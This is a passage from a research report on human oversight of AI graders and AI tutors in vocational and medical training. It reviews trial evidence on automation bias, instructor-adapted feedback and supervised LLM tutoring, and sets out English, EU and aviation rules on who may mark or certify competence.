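Examiners who mark fewer scripts may plausibly lose their sense of the standard, though none of this shows that they do. They learn what a bare pass looks like by reading many ordinary scripts, and selective grading mostly sends them unusual ones. They may also get less practice than the doctors did, because a doctor using AI still performs the whole examination, while an examiner may never open a script that the AI grader has marked. A course can check whether its examiners' standard has shifted by having them re-mark, without seeing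 the AI's marks, some older scripts on which several examiners had agreed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion is the best-supported safeguard. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI tool when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing, suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end for the same reason, but does not test this with examiners.

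Making an independent judgement first doesn't remove the tool's influence. The pathologists had already judged every image without the AI, and their assisted estimates still moved about halfway towards the AI's. But they made the assisted estimates two weeks later and may not have remembered their first ones. An examiner who has just written down a mark with a reason might hold to it more firmly. Course staff can also measure the tool's influence by comparing the written mark with the final one.

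A working course can hold back the tool's output until graders have marked the work. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), 11 teaching assistants spent a semester using a browser extension that showed AI feedback drafts only after they had finished grading, so the drafts could influence their comments but not their marks. For the marks themselves, a course could copy the procedure in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024). Ten novices and five experienced teachers marked 50 essays alone, then saw the system's scores, confidence and explanations and could revise their marks.

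The drawback is that the examiner has to do all the marking first, so the tool saves no time on those scripts and serves as a second marker instead. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) proposes this role, with the instructor re-reading exams on which the two marks differ unusually widely. A difference counts as unusual if it falls outside the range expected to contain 95 percent of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one exam in 20 will fall outside that range, however good or bad the marking is. A limit based on the size of error that matters to the course would be more useful.

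Planted errors are scripts given a deliberately wrong AI mark and mixed in with the rest to see whether the reviewer notices. Goulas and colleagues used essentially this method, which shows that it can measure detection, but they did not test whether it makes reviewers more alert. The measured detection rate is also imprecise with a realistic number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The planted errors should include marks that are too high, and someone has to correct every planted mark before results go out.

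The evidence for limiting workloads is mostly indirect. In the pathology experiment, the countdown increased reliance on the tool. Olivos and colleagues cite earlier research in which examiners became less consistent when they marked many tests without a break. Neither finding shows how many scripts an examiner can safely review in an hour. A course could find its own limit by comparing how many errors its reviewers catch early and late in a session.

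Requiring reviewers to give reasons has the weakest evidence of the four. Writing a reason should make a reviewer look at the work, but one who is short of time can copy the AI grader's explanation. Copying would be harder if the reviewer had to point to something in the script, such as "line 3 adds the two resistances as if the lamps were in series", before seeing that explanation. Reviewers should have to give reasons when they agree with the AI grader as well as when they disagree, because otherwise accepting its mark is quicker.

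## What does an instructor add to an AI tutor?

An instructor can adapt an AI tutor's feedback to the trainee. In a 2025 trial on a surgical simulator, trainees who received feedback adapted by an instructor scored higher than those who had the AI tutor alone. That result comes from one instructor, one 90-minute session and scores that the AI system itself calculated. In a school mathematics trial, human tutors sent about three-quarters of an AI tutor's messages unchanged and edited most of the others for pacing, clarity or tone. None of the main trials compared an AI tutor alone, an instructor alone and the two together, so they only partly show what an instructor adds.

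### AI tutor against instructor

Most of the surgical evidence comes from McGill University, where medical students practised removing a virtual brain tumour. They repeated a five-minute task several times and then attempted a more realistic 13-minute operation without help. A neural network scored each performance from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* reports the first trial, which divided 70 students into three groups. After each practice task, one group received feedback from an AI tutor, another from an instructor, and the third received none. The AI tutor first compared each student with experts on bleeding and forceps force, and assessed instrument movement only when the student had passed both. The instructors were two neurosurgery residents, doctors still training as surgeons. Because of the pandemic, they watched each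 student's screen remotely and chose their advice from a prepared list.

At the end of practice, the AI group averaged 0.14, compared with −0.62 for the instructor group and −0.56 for the group without feedback. On the realistic operation, the AI group led the instructor group by 0.53 points. Experts who rated videos of that operation without knowing each student's group found a much smaller gap, which was not statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, the AI group averaged 4.63 and the instructor group 4.40. The experts also rated the instructor group significantly higher than the group without feedback for instrument handling and economy of movement, a benefit that did not appear in the AI score.

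In the second trial, reported in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024), the instructors were in the same room as the students and could give advice during the task and demonstrate a technique afterwards. The AI tutor also gave spoken advice during the task, then showed clips of the student's errors. The analysis covered 97 students, including a group that received feedback only after each task.

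By the fifth practice task, the AI group led the instructor group by 0.33 points. On the realistic operation, their scores of −0.23 and −0.26 did not differ significantly. The blinded expert ratings were also close, at 4.30 and 4.11.

In both trials, the instructors did not know what the AI system measured, while the AI tutor coached students on the same or closely related measures, so the comparison favored the AI tutor. In the second trial, the instructors' students soon pressed harder with the forceps than they had at the start, but the instructors had no force readings that would have shown them the increase.

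The expert ratings are a useful check on the AI score, but they are not a firm standard either. The two expert raters gave the same rating hardly more often than chance would predict. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the AI and expert scores might be interchangeable because they were significantly correlated, but the correlation was only 0.224, so students' ranking on one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their ranking on the other.

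### Giving the instructor the AI's data

The third trial removed the instructors' disadvantage by having the AI system alert an instructor whenever it detected an error (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*).

The system monitors five measures: the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the risk of bleeding, the distance between the instrument tips, and the force on each of the two instruments. It compares each reading with an expert benchmark for that moment and registers an error when the reading stays more than one standard deviation from the benchmark for more than one second. Standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.

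Suppose, with invented figures, that the benchmark for the force on the aspirator is 0.10 newtons and the standard deviation is 0.03. A student who presses with 0.15 newtons triggers an alert if the force lasts a second and a half, but not if it lasts half a second. The delay filters out brief slips, but it would also filter out a single sharp jab.

If several errors occur together, the system deals with the most serious first, starting with injury to healthy tissue. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) lists the system's six fixed instructions, including "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance."

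Every student did six practice tasks, with feedback only on the middle four, and then the realistic operation without feedback. One group heard the fixed instructions from the AI tutor, and another heard the same words from an instructor. In the third group, the instructor saw the same alerts but chose what to say.

| | AI tutor alone | Instructor reading the AI's words | Instructor adapting the feedback |
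|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 30 | 29 | 28 |
| Instructors | None | 2 | 1 |
| Instructions over four practice tasks | 1,464 | 1,183 | 728 |
| Score on the realistic operation | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

On the realistic operation, students with adapted feedback scored 0.20 points higher than those with the AI tutor alone and 0.18 points higher than those with scripted instruction. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only barely (p = 0.049, against a threshold of 0.05). Having a person read the script made almost no difference to this score, so the benefit seems to come from what the instructor chose to say.

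The instruction counts fit that explanation. Students with the AI tutor alone received about 12 instructions in each five-minute task, while those with adapted feedback received six or seven. Only errors could trigger instructions, so the second group made fewer errors that the system could detect. A student who hears the fixed sentence about bleeding knows that something is wrong but not what to do. An instructor can point to the vessel and explain how to seal it with the forceps.

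A human voice may still have helped during practice. In the fifth task, students who heard the script from an instructor scored 0.23 points higher than those who heard it from the AI tutor. In *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary published with the trial, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman conclude that delivery matters as much as accuracy. They add that scripted instruction also beat the AI tutor on the realistic operation, but the scores were −0.32 and −0.35, which Giglio and colleagues report as no significant difference.

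### How far can the surgical result be trusted?

The trial's main weakness is that one resident taught all 28 students who received adapted feedback, while two other residents read the script. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of adapting feedback from that resident's teaching skill. A convincing test would need many instructors, not just more students, and each instructor would teach some students with the script and others in their own words.

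The AI system both triggered the feedback and scored the results, which was less unfair than in the earlier trials because all three groups received feedback on the same measures. A higher score still means only that a student came closer to the system's model of an expert, and this time the outcomes did not include blinded expert ratings.

Davidovic and colleagues offer a partial check by analysing the simulator's physical measurements. During practice, students with adapted feedback did better on several of these, including bleeding and healthy tissue removed, than students with the AI tutor alone. On the realistic operation, the only significant difference was that the students with adapted feedback pressed less hard with the aspirator. For the same operation, the AI score had shown significantly lower risks of bleeding and injury but no significant difference in aspirator force. The two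 analyses cover the same operations, so the overall lead may be real, but it is unclear what these students did better.

The groups' overall scores also did not differ significantly in the sixth practice task, the first without feedback since the baseline. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, but tiredness would not easily explain why the lead of the group with adapted feedback returned a few minutes later in a longer and harder operation. Some of that group's lead in practice may have depended on the instructor's help at the time. In the sixth task, though, the group still had a lower risk of bleeding and injury than the AI-only group, which suggests that part of the learning lasted at least that long.

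All the participants were beginners in their first years of medical school. Even the best group's average score on the realistic operation was on the novice side of zero. A surgical resident who can already control the instruments might gain less from such coaching or need a different kind. The trial was a single session and didn't measure what students remembered a week later or how they performed in an operating theatre.

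The three trials also come from the laboratory that developed the AI systems, and one researcher has a pending patent on continuous performance monitoring. This doesn't make the results wrong, especially as the 2025 trial favoured human involvement, but another laboratory should repeat the trials with its own instructors and an independent measure of skill.

### Safer hands, slower work

Coaching students on a few measures can unintentionally change others. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) studied 46 medical students and 14 experts on simulated operations. Unlike a control group, students who followed an AI-enhanced curriculum showed unintended changes in 52 measures outside it. They did less damage to healthy tissue, but their dominant-hand speed and rate of tumour removal worsened.

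A beginner may be right to slow down at first, but could stay too slow because the tutor's score gives no reason to speed up again. The 2025 trial also didn't measure how quickly students removed the tumour. An instructor who adapts feedback could notice that a student has become too cautious, but responding only to the system's alerts might make the problem worse.

Even a broader set of movement measures would cover only part of a surgeon's competence. A simulator can record how hard a student presses, but it can't assess whether they would recognise unusual anatomy, ask for help in time or stop an operation that was going badly. The scoring network detects whatever distinguishes neurosurgeons from medical students on this task, and though some of those differences protect patients, others may only be habits.

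### What do the trials show together?

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised expert ratings by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.39. This effect is much smaller than the 0.20-point lead in the 2025 trial, which used a scale only two points long. The AI score did not differ significantly between AI tutoring and expert instruction.

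Hanna and colleagues rate the certainty of the improvement as low because it depends heavily on one study with a high risk of bias. They also found that AI tutoring increased the mental effort caused by the way instruction is presented. They conclude that the evidence does not support replacing instructors. They favour combining instructors with AI, but acknowledge that this also needs testing.

The meta-analysis can't show what an instructor adds, because its definition of AI tutoring covers both systems that replace the instructor and systems that supply the instructor with data. Anyone choosing between the two for a course needs separate results for each. Its account of how studies were selected also contains errors. It reports excluding 369 of 380 full articles, which would leave 11, but then includes 40.

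### Tutors who approve every message

In surgery, the instructor added something to the AI's alerts. In the mathematics trial, the AI instead wrote the messages and a person controlled what reached the student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools over seven weeks.

When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the Eedi platform offered either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, one of 17 qualified teachers wrote every message. In the others, Google's LearnLM, an LLM trained further for teaching, drafted each message, and the teacher approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The platform chose the kind of chat at random, and students could not see which kind they had.

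The tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, or 74.4 percent, unchanged. Including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, often to remove an emoji, brings the share to 76.4 percent. Larger edits were usually still short, and the median edit altered 59 characters.

Tutors changed 44.3 percent of the drafts they edited mainly because of pacing. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. Tutors edited another 33.6 percent to clarify the facts or context and 19.5 percent to adjust the tone. They rarely changed a message because the mathematics was wrong.

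The researchers also compared how students did after each kind of help, adjusting for earlier performance.

| Result after help | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original answer | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

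Chatting with a tutor clearly helped students correct their original answer more than a hint did. The difference between human tutors and supervised LearnLM is less certain. On the next unit, LearnLM led by 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of −1.4 to 12.4. The team's statistical model gives a 93.6 percent probability that supervised LearnLM was better, which is encouraging but not strong enough to support the paper's phrase "clear advantage." Students also took the next unit on the same day, so the result is weak evidence of what they remembered later.

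Approving messages saved less labour than one might expect from the approval rate. In a small simulation after the trial, with tutors playing both tutor and student, a tutor handled an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it. But each supervised chat took longer, so the number completed per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. The team estimates that the cost per chat fell by about 14 percent. A gain of this size would not let one instructor supervise hundreds of trainees.

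### What supervision hides

The mathematics trial can't show how LearnLM would perform unsupervised, although the error count looks reassuring. A review after the trial found only five factual errors, or about 0.14 percent of drafts, and no harmful content. In one draft, LearnLM wrongly said that the student had given 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor corrected the number to 3.

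That count may be too low because tutors looked for errors while reviewing the drafts they had edited. This review could have missed wrong messages that a tutor had approved without noticing the error. Even experienced teachers can do this because of automation bias. An independent check of a random sample of approved messages would have given a better estimate.

Supervision also affected the drafts. Each message becomes part of the conversation that LearnLM uses to write the next one, so a correction early in a chat can prevent later mistakes. A typical chat had about eight turns, so if tutors' edits were spread randomly across drafts, about nine chats in ten would have included at least one. The real share is probably lower because edits tend to cluster in difficult conversations. Even so, a high approval rate for single messages doesn't mean that most whole chats could have run without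 a tutor.

No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an outside assessment of the trial, notes that the learning results exclude the effect of the errors because supervisors removed them. It also calculates that, at the trial's error rate, a student who exchanged 50 messages in each of five lessons a week would meet about 12 errors in a school year. A typical Eedi chat has far fewer messages, but the calculation shows how a rate that looks negligible can matter over a long course. In technical training, one wrong message about isolating a motor could matter more than 12 about highest common factors.

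Eedi also gave LearnLM unusually good information. The prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, all for multiple-choice problems with known answers. An electrical course could prepare similar information for a worksheet on parallel circuits, but not for every fault a trainee might find in a workshop, so the trial's error rate cannot be assumed to hold there.

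### AI alone, instructor alone, or both?

A trial needs a group with the AI tutor alone and another with both the AI tutor and an instructor to measure what the instructor adds. It also needs a group with an instructor alone to measure what the AI adds.

| Trial | AI tutor alone | Instructor alone | Instructor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGill, 2022 | Yes | Yes, remotely | No |
| McGill, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in person | No |
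| McGill, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, scripted or adapted |
| Eedi and LearnLM, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2025 surgical trial suggests that an instructor can improve on an AI tutor, but it can't show whether the AI's alerts helped the instructor. The same resident might have done just as well by watching the student without the alerts. The mathematics trial suggests that LearnLM's drafts didn't harm a tutor's results and may have improved them, but it doesn't measure what the tutor added.

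Comparing results across trials can't fill these gaps, because the trials used different instructors, students and forms of feedback. Giglio and colleagues cite an earlier McGill trial in which students improved significantly when AI feedback followed an instructor's teaching. This supports having an instructor explain the operation first and the AI monitor practice afterwards, but it doesn't show what an instructor adds once the AI tutor has taken over.

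### The instructor's contributions

Adapting feedback has the most direct support, although the evidence relies on one teacher. An alert identifies an error, and the instructor chooses a response that fits its cause. If a trainee presses too hard with a file, the instructor might correct their grip, replace a blunt file or tell them to slow down. A fixed instruction to reduce the force would be right each time but would leave the trainee to find the cause.

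An instructor adds context that the AI tutor doesn't have. One mathematics tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because its prompt contained nothing about earlier chats. Better software could supply that history, but supplying everything a workshop instructor notices would be harder, such as a meter with a worn lead or a trainee who missed last week's safety briefing. Course staff can reduce the gap by recording such facts where the tool can use them, but someone has to notice them first.

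The evidence on motivation is mixed. The mathematics tutors cut LearnLM's questions short when students were losing patience, and all five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this problem. But some of those questions required students to explain a right answer, which can reveal a misconception behind it. The trial didn't compare students who had to explain with students whose tutor let them skip the explanation, so it can't show how often the tutors were right to intervene.

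In the 2025 surgical trial, students with adapted feedback reported more negative emotions afterwards, such as frustration, than those with the AI tutor alone. Giglio and colleagues had expected human instruction to reduce these emotions. Students with adapted feedback also found the task more mentally demanding. The extra effort may have helped them learn, but the trial had only one session, so it is unknown whether they would have come back for another. An instructor may therefore improve performance without making practice more pleasant.

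An instructor can correct for a tool that measures skill too narrowly. Of an instructor's contributions, this one has the strongest reasoning behind it but the least direct evidence. A welding simulator, for example, might score the angle, speed and steadiness of the torch. A trainee could score well and still produce a weak joint on real metal because the surface was dirty, which the simulator didn't record. An instructor can have the trainee weld a real joint, bend it until it fails and examine the break. If high scorers often produce weak joints, the score needs to be revised or count for less in the course.

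## Which training and certification decisions do rules reserve for people?

In England, AI alone cannot decide a mark in any regulated qualification, including technical ones such as electrical installation. EU law does not ban this, but from 2 December 2027 AI tools that grade tests counting towards a result will need effective human oversight. Data protection law already limits important decisions made without human involvement. The EU's rules for aircraft maintenance training leave practical assessment to nominated assessors. These limits mostly do not apply to tutoring or feedback on practice work.

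### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, the bodies that design qualifications and issue results. In September 2023 it wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that the ban is also a precaution against the unfairness that bias, inaccuracy or unexplained marks could cause.

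Marking requires human judgement partly because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, quotes this definition in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. It applies the rule even where a centre, such as a college, does the marking. An instructor there can't paste trainees' portfolios into an LLM and submit its marks without reviewing them.

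Ofqual's conditions require a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence in a candidate's work, and Williamson adds that this is technically difficult to prove when an LLM does the marking. An awarding organisation can prove that it gave the LLM the whole answer, but it needs further tests to prove that the LLM used more than the first half. If the LLM ignores the end of a fault report, a trainee who corrects a wrong diagnosis there could lose marks for an error they had already put right.

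The ban covers all regulated qualifications, including vocational and technical ones, and Ofqual also regulates the final assessments of apprenticeships. The ban does not cover a manufacturer's in-house course that leads to no regulated qualification, even if the work is dangerous.

Not all automatic marking counts as AI under this policy. Ofqual uses the term for systems that can adapt beyond their original purpose and make decisions without a person. It gives computer-based marking with fixed criteria set by human experts as an example of a system that isn't AI, so a program that gives a mark for "4 A" in a circuit test should be acceptable. The distinction depends on who controls the criteria, not on how often the program is right. Fixed rules can also fail, as they did in Texas when they rejected acceptable short answers.

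Ofqual supports using AI to check the quality of human marking and to help train markers. An AI tool might pick out unusual scripts for a senior examiner, or give a second mark that prompts a review if it differs from the first. Ofqual is slightly less strict about remote invigilation, the supervision of candidates who sit an exam elsewhere. It says that using AI as the only invigilator is "unlikely" to comply.

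### How much human involvement is enough?

Ofqual has not settled this question. Williamson describes several options if AI ever became the main marker. A person could mark all the answers a second time, or only some of them. Experts could instead monitor the statistics of the marks without reading most of the work. Williamson gives the Duolingo English Test as an example of this approach. Reducing human marking saves money and leaves more candidates whose work no person has read.

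The wording of the current rule leaves some doubt about how much of the marking AI may do. Williamson's summary rules out AI as the "sole mechanism" for determining a student's mark, but an earlier passage rules out AI as a "sole or primary marker". Under the second wording, AI marking followed by an examiner's check might also break the rule.

Selective grading is a harder case. Suppose an AI grader marks 600 of 1,000 trainees' answers and instructors mark the other 400. The AI is the only marker for those 600 trainees, though not for the whole course. This would probably break the rule, because the rule concerns how each student's mark is determined. It would be much less clear whether the arrangement broke the rule if an instructor marked one of the ten questions on every trainee's paper.

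No later decision appears to have resolved this. Ofqual (2026) describes Williamson's paper as current thinking, not definitive answers, in a blog post that accompanied it in January. In *Ofqual boss*, published the same day, Ofqual's chief regulator argues that AI can't take over exam marking any time soon (Bauckham, 2026). An article in FE News, a further education trade publication, still treats the ban as current and links it to the growing complexity of vocational and apprenticeship assessment.

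### What counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act does not ban AI grading. It puts certain uses in a "high-risk" class, and a tool in that class must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant text as amended in July 2026. Four uses in education and vocational training are on the list:

- deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions
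- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing the level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

These categories are broad, so the European Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and issued a draft for consultation in May. The table applies that draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), to a technical course.

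| Use of AI | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposing marks for a test that counts towards the final result | High-risk |
| Giving hints and feedback on practice work | Not high-risk |
| Producing unit reports that a teacher uses in deciding final grades | High-risk |
| Recommending a trainee's starting level on a vocational course | High-risk |
| Watching for cheating during a certification exam | High-risk |
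| Checking homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk |
| Averaging marks with fixed weights | Exempt |
| Flagging unusual patterns in instructors' marking for a person to investigate | Exempt |

The draft relies on the difference between formative and summative assessment. A welding simulator that scores practice runs is not high-risk unless its scores are meant to count towards a certificate. A language app or electronics tutor that people choose to use in their own time is also not high-risk unless it leads to a recognised credential.

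The draft guidelines' treatment of tutors is open to challenge. The Act covers evaluations that "steer the learning process", which seems to describe a tutor that sends a trainee back to parallel circuits after a poor result. The Commission nevertheless places adaptive learning systems and intelligent tutoring systems outside the class, because they generally don't make final decisions about a person's education. This sensibly concentrates the duties on tools that can keep someone from getting a qualification. But the draft is not final, and courts would interpret the Act, not the guidelines. A tutor that decides who may move on to the next module might therefore still fall within the class.

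The European Commission classifies a tool by its intended purpose, so adding a reviewer does not take it out of the high-risk class. An AI grader that only proposes marks, for example, is still high-risk when an instructor approves each one. High-risk tools must have human oversight.

A provider can claim an exemption for a tool that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The provider must document its reasons and register the tool. The exemption never applies if the tool profiles people, which broadly means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting an AI grader into parts that look harmless, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

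The exempt tool that flags unusual marking is close to the quality checks Ofqual supports. The two regulators differ over a tool that proposes marks. In England, an awarding organisation must not let AI be the sole marker, while in the EU the provider and the college will both have duties even if an instructor makes the final decision.

Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a tool's intended purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on the provider's duties, even if it did not build the tool. A college could therefore become a provider if an instructor uses a general chatbot to grade a final exam.

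### Effective oversight from December 2027

The high-risk duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the oversight duties. The Act's general application still began in August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

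Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand a tool's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and notice when it is not working properly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop the tool. They also need to remain aware of automation bias.

Most of these duties concern what a tool lets people do. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A college therefore can't satisfy the Act by buying software with an override button if the instructor assigned to oversee it has no time to do so.

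Neither article requires a person to check every mark or specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Oversight measures must suit the tool's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no comparable rule applies to a certificate that allows someone to work on high-voltage equipment.

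### The right to contest an automated result

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a trade certificate would probably qualify because it can keep someone out of a job, but a wrong hint on a worksheet would not.

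The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, allowed by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for an examination, since a trainee who needs the certificate can hardly refuse. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

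Article 22 may still apply when a person makes the decision in name only. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI grader's mark could itself be the decision if instructors almost always approve it without looking at the work. The court has not ruled on this for marking, but a college that never changes a proposed mark would struggle to show that its instructors make the decisions.

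Trainees need enough information to challenge a result. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, which the candidate can ask to see. An AI grader's comments would presumably count too. When a significant decision relies on a high-risk tool, Article 86 of the AI Act also gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the tool's role, even if a human made the final decision.

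The UK has since moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as the people affected can contest the result and have a human intervene. The stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Data protection law might therefore permit an automated mark that Ofqual forbids, and an awarding organisation has to follow both sets of rules.

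Like appeals, these rights do little about wrong passes. Protecting passengers and colleagues from those is the job of licensing rules.

### Who assesses an aircraft mechanic

To work as a licensed aircraft mechanic in the EU, a person must show both knowledge and practical experience. Multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 75 percent, test much of the knowledge. Software can score these questions reliably from an answer key, so human judgement matters more in the practical part.

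At approved training schools, practical training follows rules known as Part-147. It includes using common tools, taking apart and reassembling aircraft parts, and joining in real maintenance work. Nominated practical assessors must assess each trainee at the end of every period in the workshop or maintenance facility. The assessors' experience and qualifications must meet criteria that the aviation authority has published or agreed to.

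The provision on practical assessment doesn't mention AI. It describes assessors as members of the school's staff, which implies they are people, but it doesn't forbid them to use software. A camera system could record whether a trainee tightened the bolts in the right order and to the right torque. The assessor would still have to judge whether the trainee had consulted the correct version of the manual and accounted for every tool before closing the panel.

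To get the mechanical licence for turbine-powered aeroplanes, a graduate of an approved course also needs two years of practical experience on aircraft in operation. The national authority, not the school, issues the licence. A wrong judgement by the school can therefore still be discovered before the graduate is allowed to certify work alone. Many trade certificates have no such second stage, so more depends on their final test.

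### A signature or an effective review?

An instructor who approves 60 AI-marked scripts in ten minutes spends ten seconds on each. This would satisfy a rule that required only a human signature. But the college could be in breach of the AI Act, because a reviewer with ten seconds per script doesn't have the support that Article 26 requires. The GDPR might also apply as if no person had taken part.

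An inspector can check within minutes that the signature is there, and after an accident investigators know whom to ask. Effective review is harder to prove, because the inspector would need to know how long reviewers spent, what they could see and which errors they missed. No regulator has set a minimum share of errors that people checking AI marks must catch. In experiments, teachers and pathologists acting as reviewers often left errors uncorrected.

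The value of a signature depends on what the signer has seen. The aircraft assessor who watched a trainee fit a part is vouching for the work itself, while an instructor who signs a list of AI marks may be confirming only that they received it. If one of those marks later proves wrong, the instructor takes the blame for an error they had no realistic chance of finding, and the college that set the workload and the company that supplied the grader may avoid it.

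Ofqual's definition of an assessor falls between these approaches. It requires a person who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved, so signing off work without reading it should not count as marking. But the definition doesn't cover how an awarding organisation can show that a judgement took place. A sound rule for certificates would require a named person and evidence that they examined the work.

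### Should some decisions stay with people?

Accountability is the strongest reason to let only people certify competence. An examiner can explain a mark, defend it before an appeal panel and lose the right to examine if their work is poor. Software cannot be held accountable in these ways, and an LLM's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at the mark. Williamson also points out that students in England expect experts to judge their work, and that an opaque system can damage public confidence even if it is accurate.

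Williamson describes an argument by the philosopher Zerilli and colleagues that critics apply a double standard when they expect more transparency from AI than from people, whose reasoning is also opaque. An examiner, for example, can't fully explain why one report felt like a 6 and another like a 7. Maclure, another philosopher Williamson discusses, replies that this comparison overlooks institutions. Courts use procedures designed to limit judges' errors rather than relying on the clear reasoning of a single judge. Examination boards similarly train markers, compare their standards and monitor their work.

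Maclure's reply is convincing for an examination board with hundreds of markers, but less so for a small workshop course where one instructor teaches, sets the test and marks it with nobody checking. Maclure also gives no reason why an institution could not apply similar procedures to an AI grader.

A fixed ban has drawbacks. Human marking is slow and expensive, and a trainee who waits six weeks for a result may lose a job offer. The result can also depend on who marks the work. If an AI grader proved more accurate than instructors at a particular task, a ban would require a college to keep the less accurate method.

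The savings from removing the ban may be smaller than they look. Williamson cites researchers who recommend checking an automatic grader on each new exam, which requires people to mark a sample of the answers. A large language test that reuses similar tasks can spread that cost over many candidates, but a maintenance course with twenty trainees has few people to spread it over. Replacing examiners could also leave too few experienced people to take over if the grader fails during a marking season.

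Williamson accepts that AI marks could be justified in high-stakes assessment under the right conditions, but finds that current evidence doesn't support them in general. Ofqual's ban is therefore reasonable for now, provided it allows exceptions for particular qualifications where someone produces supporting evidence. Routine calculations with one correct answer are the obvious place to start. A practical test of whether someone can safely isolate a motor is a poor candidate, because the examiner must also be able to stop the test if the trainee reaches for a live terminal.

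## How should a course be organised so that its checks work?

Course staff should sort tasks by how much harm an undetected error could do and how easily someone could find it. Ordinary software can then check numbers, while instructors check a sample of the AI tutor's explanations and review every mark that counts towards a certificate. An examiner judges practical skill without the tool. Researchers have tested parts of such a design, but not the whole design together.

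This example course and its figures are invented. Over 12 weeks, 120 trainees learn electrical maintenance. Each hands in a sheet of calculations every week (1,440 in total) and writes four lab reports (480 in total). At the end, each takes a practical test that includes isolating a motor, which means disconnecting it from its power supply so that nobody can switch it on during the work. An AI tutor answers questions at any hour, and an AI grader proposes marks and comments for the lab reports. The weekly sheets are practice, but the reports and the practical test count towards a certificate.

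### Sorting the tasks

For each task, staff ask what harm an undetected error would cause and whether someone could check the tool's output with reasonable effort, without relying on the tool's own explanation.

| | Someone can check it with reasonable effort | Checking is slow or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| An undetected error costs little | Automatic checking: numbers on the weekly sheets | Sampled review: the tutor's explanations |
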